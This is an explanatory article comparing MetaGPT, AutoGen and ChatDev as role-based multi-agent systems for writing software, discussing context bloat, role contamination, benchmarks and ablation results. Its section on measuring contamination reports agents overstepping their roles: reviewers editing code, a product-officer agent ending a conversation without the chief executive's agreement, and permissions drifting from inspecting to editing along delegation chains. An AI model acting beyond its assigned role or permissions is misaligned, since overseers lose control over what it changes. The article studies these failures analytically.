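# Role-based multi-agent architectures for software engineering: MetaGPT, AutoGen and the evidence for dividing work among agents

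## What a role is, and the three problems roles are meant to solve

A role-based multi-agent architecture divides one job among several language-model agents and gives each a bounded part. In software engineering, the roles usually copy those of a human company. One agent writes the requirements, another designs the system, and others program, test or review. MetaGPT, a framework from 2023, fixes the job roles in advance and has its agents hand documents to one another. AutoGen, which Microsoft researchers released the same year, has its agents talk to one another. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, includes *Role-based Cooperation* among its design patterns for agent systems, and lists clearer accountability among the benefits and communication overhead as the drawback.

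The usual justification for the overhead of using several agents is that a single agent doing everything runs into three problems. Material left over from one task interferes with the next, results vary from run to run, and the text the model has to read keeps growing.

### Agents and their context

A language model takes a stretch of text and continues it one token (roughly three-quarters of an English word) at a time. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no record of earlier requests. An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software around the model, called the harness, sends it instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a test. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until the model replies without requesting a tool.

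Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* shortens this definition of an agent to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into instructions (the starting state), a conversation trace (the current state) and tools (the means of action). The harness can also supply memory and permission limits, as *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes.

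The context is all the text that the model receives for one reply: instructions, tool descriptions, files, earlier messages and tool output. Since the model remembers nothing between calls, the harness normally sends the whole history again each time. Anthropic's API documentation tells developers to do this, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same practice in OpenAI's coding agent, where the prompt for each new turn includes the messages and tool calls from previous turns. Anthropic has a beta feature that stores the conversation on its servers, so the developer sends only the new messages, but the model still works from the accumulated conversation. Anything that enters the context stays there for later calls unless something removes it.

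### One agent builds a booking site

Suppose a tennis club asks a single agent to build a small web application where members can book a court. The instructions tell the agent to plan, write, test and review the application, and to reach a working version quickly. They also set one firm rule, that no two bookings may overlap.

The agent first plans five files and a small database. It decides to check for overlaps in the browser and notes that this is faster. Then it writes the files. When a library fails to install, the agent tries two others, and each attempt leaves a page of error messages in its context. Most of its tests pass, but none covers two members pressing the button at the same moment, which gives both of them the court. The agent then starts the review.

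By the time the agent reviews the code, its context contains the argument for the shortcut, a remark from the coding stage that the feature is complete, and an instruction about speed that made sense for a first draft. All of this influences the review, along with the code itself. The agent may approve the browser check because the plan endorsed it, or it may drop the review halfway and go back to programming, leaving the new code unreviewed. This is role contamination, in which the instructions, history or duties of one job affect how an agent does another.

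If the club sends the same request again, it may get a different application. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. Small early differences grow because each later step builds on the text so far. On the second run, the agent might put the overlap check in the database, where it works. Such differences between repeated runs on one task, whether in correctness, structure or cost, are called output variance.

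Context bloat is the buildup of material in the context that the current step does not need, here the error pages from the failed installations. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages accumulate until the agent hits the token limit or its owner pays for text that no longer helps. Anthropic's engineers also report "context rot", meaning that a model's recall of information from its context gradually becomes less accurate as the context gets longer. They attribute this partly to training data, in which short sequences outnumber long ones, and partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so a context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs of tokens to relate.

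How much this hurts a working agent is less clear. *CodeDelegator* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on 50 airline customer-service tasks with an agent that acts by writing code. Its contexts averaged 15,700 tokens, against 9,400 for an agent that makes ordinary tool calls, and the two succeeded about equally often (59% and 60%). Among the code-writing runs, longer contexts were associated with failure on easy and hard tasks, with no clear pattern on tasks of medium difficulty. The paper interprets this as damage from accumulated debugging traces. The result is suggestive, but failing runs may have longer contexts because they produce more error messages, and grouping the tasks by difficulty does not rule this out.

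Bloat and contamination both come from the history, and people often confuse them. One stale sentence about speed can mislead a review while adding almost nothing to the history's length, and ten pages of installation log may only cost money and dilute attention. The remedies also differ, because summarising the history can reduce bloat without removing contamination. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises a long history by keeping architectural decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output. On the booking site, that would remove the logs but probably keep the decision to check overlaps in the browser.

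### What researchers count in place of contamination

"Role contamination" is not a standard measure. The closest use of the word "contamination" is in *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which counts cases of role overstepping and lists contamination of the shared context among the consequences. An agent oversteps when it does anything that the instructions assign to another role. The paper's example is a code reviewer that edits the code.

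Papers use various terms for agents departing from their roles. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes overstepping. It adds a numerical "role clarity" score, which compares an agent's text with every role description in the team and is highest when the text resembles only the agent's own description. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) defines "role drift" as a breach of a role's contract in a single turn, such as a verifier beginning to plan. A factually correct message can still count as role drift. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower term, "role takeover", for a verifier editing the work it should be judging. Cemri and colleagues include "disobey role specification" among the 14 failure modes in their taxonomy, and give the example of a product-officer agent that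 ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes "authority drift", where permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit them somewhere along a chain of delegation.

The rates reported for these terms are not comparable. Cemri and colleagues put disobeyed role specifications at 1.5% in a collection of more than 1,600 transcripts, many of them from large models such as GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues found at least one overstepping agent in 42.67% of tasks when they ran ChatDev, a simulated software company, on a small model with seven billion parameters. The models and the definitions both contribute to the gap, and nobody has separated their effects. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has a "role issues" category, which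 makes up 3.8% of reported problems, but it covers ordinary software bugs. In most of them the framework failed to assign a role at all, and in a few it logged the wrong label.

More basically, nearly all of these measures require a team. The tennis club's lone agent has no role boundary to overstep, so an overstepping rate cannot measure how badly its planning interfered with its reviewing. The rate does show whether a division of labour holds once someone has set it up.

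### The four things a role can contain

A role differs from a task, a distinction that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, also draws. "Add the overlap check" is a task. A role belongs to the agent and lasts across tasks, and most software teams fix the roles before work starts. What exactly the agent receives along with its role varies a good deal, and four things are worth keeping apart:

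- a label, such as "you are a senior code reviewer";
- duties and prohibitions: report defects, do not edit the code;
- a view of the information, so that the reviewer gets the requirements and the code but not the planner's argument for the shortcut;
- tools and permissions, so that the reviewer can open files but has no means of changing them.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. Each agent also subscribes to the kinds of message that concern it, so the architect follows the product requirements and can mostly ignore the tester's documents. Agents have different skills too. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

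A role's label and duties are only text in the context, which the model may or may not follow. Zhou and colleagues describe such limits as "soft" and say they weaken over long exchanges. Permissions and, in many designs, what information the agent sees are set outside the model, so a reviewer without write access cannot edit the code, whatever its context contains. A prompt-only role exists in the instructions alone, while an enforced role has limits set by permissions, separate workspaces or fixed message formats. TeamBench takes enforcement furthest. Kim and colleagues put each agent in its own container, and no single agent can do all three of reading the full requirements, changing the code and certifying the result.

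The four parts of a role also address different problems. Restricting an agent's view can shorten its context, which a label cannot do, and keeps the planner's argument away from the reviewer. Withholding the editing tool stops a reviewer from rewriting the code but does not improve its judgement. So an experiment that changes a job title and one that cuts off access to files test different claims, even if both report on "roles". Much of the disagreement in this literature seems to come from people testing different parts of a role.

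### pass@1 and the main benchmarks

Most studies of coding systems report pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves on a single attempt, where "solves" means that the code passes the benchmark's tests. Hong and colleagues use the general form. If a system produces *n* solutions to a problem and *c* of them are correct, its score on that problem is

$$1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{n-c-i}{n-i}$$

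The product is the chance that *k* solutions, picked at random from the *n*, are all wrong, and pass@k is the average score over all problems. When *k* = 1, the score on a problem is *c/n*, the success rate. The similarly written pass^k is much stricter. On the leaderboard of the data company Snorkel AI (2026), pass@3 credits a task if at least one of three trials succeeds, and pass^3 only if all three do.

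The distinction matters because pass@1 does not show output variance. A system that always solves the same half of the problems and one that solves every problem half the time both score 50% on pass@1, but on pass^3 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 12.5%. Real agents lie somewhere between. In the experiments of Fei and colleagues, a single agent handling retail customer requests passed 79.6% of the time on one attempt and 58.8% of the time on all four of four attempts. If every task had the same 79.6% chance of success, the second figure would be about 40%, so the failures cluster in particular tasks. The drop of about 21 points comes from tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

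Two of the three benchmarks that recur are HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten problems that each describe a function and include tests, and MBPP, which has 427 short Python tasks on core concepts and the standard library. MetaGPT set records on both in 2023, with pass@1 scores of 85.9% and 87.7%. Leading models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. CodeSOTA's *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified* gives 97.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves about four problems unsolved. The comparison of leading models that R&D World (2026) published in June includes neither benchmark. The problems are also so small that a team of five agents has little work to divide.

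SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work. Its 500 tasks come from issues that people reported in open-source Python projects such as Django and matplotlib, and human checkers validated this subset of the original 2,294 (Digital Applied, 2026). By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%. Scores are lower on its harder successors. The same model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and in July Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench on a single trial.

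The agent teams in studies often score far below these figures. The best team that Maliha and colleagues tested, in a November 2026 paper, resolved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A gain at that level may not carry over to a model that resolves nearly every task alone.

### Four views of what roles are for

Hong and colleagues model MetaGPT on human companies, whose standard operating procedures fix the order of the steps and the document each step must produce. They argue that agents with fixed job roles and prescribed documents make fewer errors than agents that chat.

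AutoGen treats a role as a way of taking part in a conversation. Agents with different instructions and tools exchange messages, a person can join in, and the conversation can determine the order of work.

Some engineers prefer a single agent. Gordon (2026) argues in *Context Is the Bottleneck* that a single model that can fit the whole task in its context will almost always beat a team that has to coordinate, and that teams exist only because contexts are finite. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, points out that the showcase projects that used many agents, including a web browser and a C compiler, share a simple, checkable criterion for success that most real software lacks.

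On the last view, job titles are incidental, and a role is useful because it limits what an agent can see and do. Fei and colleagues start a fresh coding agent for each piece of work, give it only the specification for that piece, and discard its debugging history afterwards. Anthropic describes subagents that may each read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

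## MetaGPT: fixed job roles that hand over documents

MetaGPT organizes its agents like the staff of a company. A user types one line, such as a request for the number puzzle 2048, and five agents with job titles produce a requirements document, a design, a task list, code and tests, always in that order. Hong and colleagues summarize the approach in the project's documentation as "Code = SOP(Team)". People write the standard operating procedure (SOP), and the language model carries out each step.

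### The argument for a written procedure

The simplest way to build a team of agents is to chain them, so that the output of one model call becomes the input of the next. Models sometimes hallucinate, producing false or invented content as fluently as true content, and the next agent in the chain has no easy way to notice. If the first agent invents a requirement, the second designs for it and the third writes the code. Hong and colleagues call these compounding errors cascading hallucinations, and compare unstructured talk between agents to the game of telephone, in which a sentence whispered from player to player comes out garbled.

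As a rough illustration, suppose each of five agents makes a mistake one time in ten, independently of the others. About 41% of runs then contain at least one mistake. If a check at each step catches half of the mistakes, about 23% of runs still contain one.

Hong and colleagues think free conversation makes matters worse. Agents in earlier role-playing systems sometimes repeated instructions to one another or got stuck in endless exchanges. The paper jokingly describes a product manager and an architect who say hello and ask about lunch. Such messages also lengthen the context of every agent that receives them.

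Many companies adopted standard procedures because they had long had trouble passing information from one specialist to the next. A product manager fills in a requirements document with standard headings, so the architect knows where to look in it. Hong and colleagues expect similar procedures to help agents. A narrow task with a prescribed output leaves a model less to invent than a vague instruction to build an application, and a document with fixed headings is less likely to omit something or stray off topic. Later agents can also check their own work against the document.

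DeepWisdom, the company behind MetaGPT, still makes this case for its commercial product. Atoms' *Agentic Workflows Aren't New* (2026) describes the approach as trading "a little rigidity for a lot of predictability", and adds that a person can review a requirements document, a design and a plan far more easily than a 200-turn conversation. The point about review seems right, but the essay offers no measurements of predictability. The MetaGPT paper reports repeated runs with standard deviations only for plain GPT models, not for a team of agents.

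Documents pass on bad decisions as well as good ones. If the architect's design for the tennis club's booking site puts the overlap check in the browser, the engineer will build it there, and the clean format may even make the decision look more settled than it was. MetaGPT guards against this by keeping the requirements document available to everyone downstream. That document still contains the product manager's rule that no two bookings may overlap, so an engineer or tester can at least check the design against it.

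### Five jobs and their documents

Each agent runs the usual loop of model calls and tool calls. MetaGPT adds a starting point and a required output for every job.

| Role | Starts from | Must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Product requirements document: goals, user stories, analysis of competing products, list of requirements |
| Architect | Requirements document | System design: technical approach, list of files, data structures, interfaces, diagram of which part calls which |
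| Project manager | System design | Task list, with each code file as a separate task |
| Engineer | Task list, requirements and design | The code, file by file |
| QA engineer | The code | Unit tests, and fixes for the bugs they expose |

A user story states one need from the user's point of view, such as wanting to see which courts are free on Saturday. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the code and checks the result.

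The architect does much of the difficult work, deciding which files will exist, what each contains and the order in which the parts call one another. Hong and colleagues write that, given the file structure and function definitions, an engineer needs only fundamental development skills to finish. This makes the engineer's job easier to do well, but an error in the design reaches every file.

MetaGPT uses all four things a role can contain (a label, duties, a view of the information, and tools), but it enforces them unevenly. The agents have different tools, but the document formats are closer to a request, since each agent is prompted to fill in a schema set for its role. In an experimental version, each agent also rewrites the list of constraints in its role's text before a new project, after reviewing the feedback on earlier ones, while the document formats stay the same.

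### The shared message pool

MetaGPT's agents share documents through one message pool. Each agent publishes its documents there, and any agent can fetch what it needs directly. If five agents talked in pairs instead, they would have ten possible channels, and an architect who needed a detail from the product manager would have to ask and wait for the reply.

Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document that matter to its job, because reading everything in the pool would soon overload it. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived. The architect waits for the requirements document, and the engineer waits for the task list. These dependencies set the order of work, so the framework does not need a manager to decide who goes next.

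This helps with both context bloat and contamination. The architect may weigh three database designs before choosing one, but only the finished document goes into the pool, so the rejected options don't fill up the engineer's context. It also leaves out the architect's reasons, which an engineer might want if the chosen design doesn't work. The barrier against contamination is weak because subscription only determines what an agent sees by default. The pool remains open, so a QA engineer can still read the architect's justification for a shortcut if it is in the pool.

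### Running the code

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code by reading it, and they overlooked errors because the reviewing model hallucinated too. Hong and colleagues then let the engineer run the code:

1. The engineer writes code from the requirements and the design.
2. It writes unit tests for that code and runs them.
3. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next task.
4. If they fail, it looks through its stored messages, compares the code with the requirements document and the design, and tries a fix.
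5. It repeats this until the tests pass or it has made three retries.

The cap of three stops the loop from consuming tokens forever on a problem the model cannot solve. The loop can miss errors because the engineer writes the tests for its own code. If the engineer misreads a requirement, it can build the same misreading into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

The engineer also codes, tests and debugs in one context, working from its own record of earlier runs and fixes. A separate tester would not have to read that history. The framework's most useful check therefore comes from a single agent with access to a Python interpreter and has little to do with the division of labour.

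### One request, from start to finish

Hong and colleagues print a sample project in an appendix. The user asks for a Python program with a graphical interface for drawing images.

The product manager's document opens by misstating the request as "The boss requires a Python3 GUI color meter", a tool that reports the red, green and blue values of whatever the mouse is pointing at. It then gives three goals, three user stories and a comparison of five existing colour pickers. The architect picks Tkinter, Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, and an image library that can read pixels off the screen, then lists four files. The design ends with a section for anything unclear, where the architect writes, "The requirement is clear to me."

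The project manager divides the files into tasks. The appendix prints only one of the engineer's files, which defines a button that opens a colour-selection window and remembers the chosen colour, starting with black. The code in this file does not read pixels off the screen. The QA engineer writes two tests, one checking that the starting colour is black and the other that a colour set to white comes back as white. The project ends with a screenshot of a drawing program.

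Documents from two different projects most likely ended up in one appendix, since the captions of the accompanying diagrams all refer to a drawing app. Even so, every printed document follows its template, and no confusion is recorded under the heading meant for it. The architect's template includes a prompt to question the requirements document, but no step in the pipeline compares that document with what the user typed. If a product manager did misread a request this badly, the four agents after it could all do their jobs correctly and still deliver the wrong program.

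The tests are also weak. In the printed test file, the line that imports the engineer's class is commented out, so running the file alone would cause an error. With the import restored, the second test only sets a value and reads it back.

### What the benchmarks measured

Hong and colleagues presented MetaGPT's pass@1 scores, 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, as a new state of the art. They compared the HumanEval score with the 67% that OpenAI's technical report gives for GPT-4 on its own. This comparison makes MetaGPT look almost 19 points better than the model it runs on.

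The MetaGPT paper's own appendix narrows that gap considerably. It reports five HumanEval runs of one version of GPT-4 in each of three set-ups. Given only the problem, GPT-4 averaged 72.4%. Adding a short script to extract the code from the reply raised this to 81.2%, because many of the failures had been formatting errors. An instruction to reply only with Python code worked nearly as well, at 80.0%, and raised the weaker GPT-3.5 from 35.7% to 57.7%.

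Letting the engineer run its code raised MetaGPT's score by 4.2 points on HumanEval, or about seven of the 164 problems, and by 5.4 points on MBPP. Without that step, MetaGPT scored about 81.7% on HumanEval, while a single call to GPT-4 plus the extraction script averaged 81.2%, with individual runs between 78.7% and 82.9%. If both used comparable versions of GPT-4, the roles and documents added almost nothing on this benchmark, and the gain came from executing code, which a single agent can also do. This is not very surprising, because such small problems leave a product manager little to do. The repeated baseline runs cover only HumanEval, so the same comparison is not possible for MBPP.

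Hong and colleagues built a third benchmark, SoftwareDev, for work that is more like a project. It has 70 requests for small programs, and they compared MetaGPT with other systems on seven of these: the games Snake, 2048, Flappy Bird, brick breaker and tank battle, a viewer for Excel files, and a program for managing customer records. People rated the executability of each result from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). The main comparison was with ChatDev, a simulated company in which pairs of agents settle each phase in conversation (Qian, Liu and colleagues, *ChatDev*, 2023).

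MetaGPT averaged 3.75 against ChatDev's 2.25. It was also faster (541 seconds against 762), and its programs needed fewer corrections by hand, 0.83 per project against 2.5, where a correction typically means changing up to three lines. An appendix gives slightly different averages for the same seven tasks, 3.9 and 2.1, and reports that three other systems, AutoGPT, LangChain and AgentVerse, received the lowest rating on every task. Outscoring systems that cannot produce a working Snake game is weak evidence of MetaGPT's quality. The seven tasks may also have been easier for MetaGPT than the full set of 70. Without the run-and-debug loop, it averaged 3.67 in the main comparison and 3.36 over all 70.

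MetaGPT used more tokens per project than ChatDev (31,255 against 19,292), but it wrote more than three times as much code, so it used 124.3 tokens per line compared with ChatDev's 248.9. Hong and colleagues call this ratio productivity and treat a low value as good. It is a poor measure of quality because a system can improve its score by writing longer programs, and nobody checked whether these programs needed 251 lines or whether 80 would have been enough.

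On SoftwareDev, running the code barely changed the executability rating (3.67 to 3.75) but cut manual corrections from 2.25 to 0.83. Without this loop, MetaGPT's programs needed almost as many corrections as ChatDev's.

A smaller experiment gives more direct support for including a product manager. On five SoftwareDev tasks, Hong and colleagues compared requests averaging 13 words with more detailed ones averaging 42. MetaGPT scored 3.8 on the short requests and 4.0 on the long ones. This fits the claim that the pipeline can fill in what a user leaves out, but five tasks are too few to establish it, and GPT-4 alone might have done the same.

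### Removing roles one at a time

People cite an ablation experiment as evidence for the value of MetaGPT's roles. Hong and colleagues removed agents from the team and measured what changed, starting with the engineer alone.

| Team | Lines of code | Cost | Corrections by hand | Executability (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
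| Engineer, product manager, architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Going from one agent to four raised the average score from 1.0 (unusable) to 4.0 (flawless) and cost about 51% more. The test used only two tasks, so the result is less striking than it would be on a large sample. The engineer working alone failed at both tasks, and the full team got top marks on both. If one of the team's programs had scored 2 instead of 4, the team's average would have fallen to 3.0.

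In the ablation, corrections fall with every added role, but executability does not always rise. This only partly supports the conclusion of Hong and colleagues that adding roles consistently improves both. Adding a project manager to the engineer and product manager left executability at 2.0, but adding one when an architect was also present raised it from 2.5 to 4.0. Perhaps a task list is only useful when there is a design to divide up, but with two tasks this could easily be noise. The ablation did not test the fifth role, the QA engineer.

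A larger problem is that removing an agent also removes its document. The lone engineer had no written requirements or design to work from, and it made fewer model calls. It may have failed because it had no other agents to work with, or because nothing had been planned. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a single agent write the requirements, the design, the task list and then the code, and comparing the result with that of four agents doing the same work. Qian and colleagues instead deleted the role descriptions from ChatDev while keeping its workflow, and quality fell.

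Neither experiment varies the model. When Hong and colleagues did so on five SoftwareDev tasks, with the team held constant, executability went from 3.8 with GPT-4 to 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with the open-source DeepSeek Coder. This 2.4-point spread is almost as large as the 3.0-point difference between one agent and four in the ablation, so a procedure evidently does not make up for a model that cannot carry out the steps.

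### ChatDev's comparison, in which the order reverses

Qian and colleagues made the same comparison and got the opposite result. In their tests, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. ChatDev also scored higher on every other quality measure.

The two papers define "executability" differently. Hong and colleagues use a person's rating of how well the program works, while Qian and colleagues use the share of programs that compile and start. A game that opens a window but ignores the keyboard counts as a success under the second definition and would probably get a 2 out of 4 under the first. Qian and colleagues add two automatic measures. Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, such as a function that the agent left for later. Consistency is how closely the code matches the request, measured by turning both into lists of numbers that represent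 their meaning and comparing them. They multiply executability, completeness and consistency to get an overall quality score, on which ChatDev got 0.395 and MetaGPT 0.152.

Different definitions cannot explain the whole reversal. Qian and colleagues also showed people pairs of finished programs and asked which they preferred. This is much closer to what Hong and colleagues measured, but the result was still the opposite of theirs. People chose ChatDev's program 88% of the time and MetaGPT's 8%. When GPT-4 judged, the margin shrank to 57% against 37.5%.

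The models and the tasks probably explain more. Qian and colleagues ran every system on GPT-3.5, whereas the MetaGPT results that name a model mostly come from GPT-4. A pipeline whose architect has to produce a full set of interfaces and diagrams may depend more on a strong model than a series of short conversations does, which would fit MetaGPT's own drop from 3.8 to 2.8. Qian and colleagues also drew on 1,200 software descriptions in 40 categories, a much broader sample than seven programs, most of them well-known games. Finally, each group compared its own system with a rival's that it knew less well, which can favor its own system even if the group is honest.

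The ranking on token efficiency also reverses. Dividing Qian and colleagues' token counts by their line counts gives about 191 tokens per line for MetaGPT and 159 for ChatDev. GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step, used about 102, the best result of the three on the measure that Hong and colleagues call productivity.

GPT-Engineer is the most informative system in the comparison for judging roles, because it has no division of labour. ChatDev and MetaGPT both divide work by job title, so comparing them tests whether agents should pass on documents or talk. MetaGPT produced more programs that ran than GPT-Engineer did (41% against 36%) but slightly fewer free of placeholders (48% against 50%). Its overall quality score was 0.152 to GPT-Engineer's 0.142, and it used four times the tokens and took ten times as long. ChatDev did far better than both, which weakens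 the case for fixed documents and suggests that what a team adds on a model of that strength depends heavily on how its members work together.

### From research framework to commercial product

Hong and colleagues released MetaGPT as open-source software in June 2023, and the International Conference on Learning Representations selected the paper for an oral presentation the following January. Early versions followed the company model closely. Version 0.7.0, released in February 2024, let users assign a different language model to each role.

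The group's research then moved away from handwritten procedures and from MetaGPT's original premise that human companies had already found the right one. AFlow, which appeared in October 2024, treats a workflow as a program and searches for a better one by testing candidates and keeping what works.

DeepWisdom launched a commercial version, MGX (short for MetaGPT X), in February 2025. Its launch statement on Product Hunt, a site where companies introduce new products, lists the roles of team leader, product manager, architect, engineer and data analyst. Users could also address any of them directly by typing @ and a name, according to DeepWisdom's *MGX Introduction*, so the fixed sequence was no longer the only way to work. Reviewers on Product Hunt praise the speed and the requirements documents, but complain of instability, weak handling of context, and bugs that could break a project.

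On 13 January 2026 the company relaunched MGX as Atoms. Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms* gives DeepWisdom's own figures for MGX: about 500,000 registered users within a month of launch, and more than 10,000 applications a day by September 2025. The investor Cathay Capital (2026) puts the company's total funding at $31 million.

The team of agents in Atoms has changed since the 2023 paper. Atoms' *Mike, AI Team Leader* describes an agent that plans a project and assigns work to seven others, who cover research, requirements, architecture, engineering, search-engine optimisation, advertising and data analysis. The team no longer includes a project manager or a QA engineer, but the agents still hand over documents, each reading the previous agent's output. Mike also stops to ask for the user's approval on scope, technology and launch. In 2023, Hong and colleagues listed the difficulty of interrupting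 a running agent among MetaGPT's limitations, and an approval step after the requirements document is a sensible remedy for the kind of mismatch in their appendix. The company has also softened its case for roles a little. Asked why one would not just use a single agent, Atoms answers, "You can, and sometimes you should", before arguing that a single context becomes noisy as tasks grow.

Work on the open-source framework has meanwhile largely stopped. The newest packaged release, 0.8.2, belongs to a series that began in March 2024. beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated assessment from May, dates the last code change to 21 January 2026, eight days after the Atoms launch, and rates the project as "dying" despite its 68,000 GitHub stars. Researchers still run MetaGPT to study how agent teams fail, and they use it as the standard example of a team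 with fixed roles. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to argue that roles assigned in advance cope badly with work that changes along the way.

DeepWisdom's founder, Wu Chenglin, seems to share some of that worry about human teams. Cheng reports his view that rigid divisions of labour created hidden costs in his earlier jobs. His core team has fewer than 15 people, who each work across the front end, back end, algorithms and testing to minimise handoffs.

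## AutoGen: roles as participants in a conversation

MetaGPT fixes the jobs, the documents and the order of work in advance, while AutoGen leaves these choices to the developer. AutoGen is a general-purpose library for building teams of agents, and it requires only that the agents work by sending each other messages. A role in AutoGen is whatever the developer gives one participant in the conversation, which may be instructions, tools or input from a person.

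### The argument for conversation

Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, give three reasons to expect conversation between agents to work. First, models tuned for chat can respond to feedback, so one agent can usefully criticise or check another's work. Second, a single model shows different abilities depending on its prompt and settings, so conversations between differently configured copies can combine those abilities in a modular way. Third, models do better on complicated tasks when these are split into simpler ones, and agents can do the splitting as they talk.

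The point about configuration is the one that concerns roles, and it isn't based on how human companies work. A developer might want a code writer and a safety checker, or two chess players and a referee. Modularity is partly for the developer's convenience. Wu and colleagues note that a developer can build, test and maintain each agent separately, which would be a benefit even if the team wrote no better code than a single agent.

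The AutoGen paper describes a preliminary check of whether other agent systems could solve mathematics problems. MetaGPT was given a school exercise in simplifying a fraction containing square roots. Its product manager agent wrote that the boss wanted "a successful product that is efficient", added user stories and compared six imaginary competitors, and the experimenter then aborted the run. This is hardly a fair test of a system built to write software, but it shows that the procedure can treat a request its designers did not foresee as a product to develop.

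Role-playing without tools did no better. In CAMEL, an earlier framework in which two agents talk in assigned roles, a "Math Solver" and a "Python Programmer" attempted the same exercise. Their code could not run, and they kept talking without reaching an answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that conversation and simple role-playing are not enough unless the agents also have capabilities such as running code.

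### Assistant and user proxy

AutoGen's basic component is the conversable agent, which can send and receive messages and keeps them as its own context. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, a tool or any combination of these.

The library includes two ready-made agents. The assistant agent uses a language model to write code or text. The user proxy agent stands in for the user. It can ask a person for input, and if the person gives none, it runs any code in the assistant's last message. A setting controls how often it asks. Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with a person answering at every turn and to switch to full autonomy only after the system has worked on a small scale.

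AutoGen uses the word "agent" more loosely than most of the literature. The standard user proxy contains no language model, so an assistant and a user proxy together are one model with one growing history, plus a program that runs the model's code and returns the output. Most people would call that a single agent, with the user proxy as its harness. Several of AutoGen's published results come from this pair, so they are not evidence for dividing work among models.

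### Replying and stopping

AutoGen agents converse by a rule called auto-reply. When an agent receives a message, it generates a reply and sends it back to the sender, unless a termination condition holds. This lets two agents keep working from an opening message without a central program to direct them. A developer can also register a custom reply function, for instance one that consults a third agent before answering.

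Developers can control an AutoGen conversation, including when it ends, through natural language or Python code. The assistant's default instructions tell the model to fix its code and try again if the last result shows an error, and to reply with "TERMINATE" once everything is done. Python code can set the termination condition, cap the number of automatic replies and determine when to request human input. Developers can also combine the two methods. A reply function can use a model to choose the next step, and a model can call a function that returns control to code.

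The two kinds of control differ in the same way as prompt-only and enforced roles. A model can omit the stop word or write it before the work is finished, whereas a cap on replies applies regardless of what the model writes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models do not follow every instruction, and advise developers to build other mechanisms to handle the cases where they don't.

### One coding exchange

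Wu and colleagues print the whole conversation in which AutoGen solved the fraction exercise. The problem is to simplify

$$\frac{\sqrt{160}}{\sqrt{252}} \times \frac{\sqrt{245}}{\sqrt{108}}$$

The user proxy first sends the problem to the assistant. The assistant's model replies with a sentence proposing sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, followed by a short program that builds the expression, simplifies it and prints the result.

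That message triggers the user proxy's auto-reply. Because no person intervenes, the proxy finds the code in the message, runs it and sends back the exit code, 0, which means the program finished without an error, and the output, 5*sqrt(42)/27. The assistant's context now holds the problem, its own program and the result. Its model generates the reply "TERMINATE", and the conversation ends with the correct answer after four messages.

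A failure would make the exchange longer without changing its form. Suppose the tennis club's assistant writes the overlap check for the booking site, and the program crashes because a library is missing. The user proxy returns the error text, the assistant sends a corrected program, and the pair continues until the code runs or they reach the cap on replies. Every failed attempt stays in the assistant's history, so this pair has the same context bloat as the single agent that built the whole site. An exit code of 0 is also weak evidence that the code is correct, because the browser check that lets two members book the same court would run without an error too.

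The same pair solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, against 55.18% for GPT-4 alone. Only one of the two participants has a model, so the 14-point gain comes from running code and reading the output, as did MetaGPT's gain on HumanEval.

### The group chat and its manager

With more than two participants, something has to decide who speaks. In AutoGen's group chat, a manager repeats three steps:

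1. It selects the next speaker, normally by giving a model the conversation so far and asking which role should speak.
2. It asks that agent for a reply and collects it.
3. It broadcasts the reply to all the other participants.

In the example Wu and colleagues test, the participants are a user proxy for human input, an engineer that writes code and fixes bugs, a critic that reviews the code, and an executor that runs it. If the tennis club used this team, the manager might first pick the engineer, which posts a booking page with the overlap check in the browser and says this is the faster option. The broadcast adds both the code and that remark to the critic's context. When the manager then picks the critic, the critic has its own instructions and did not choose the shortcut, but it has already read the engineer's argument for it.

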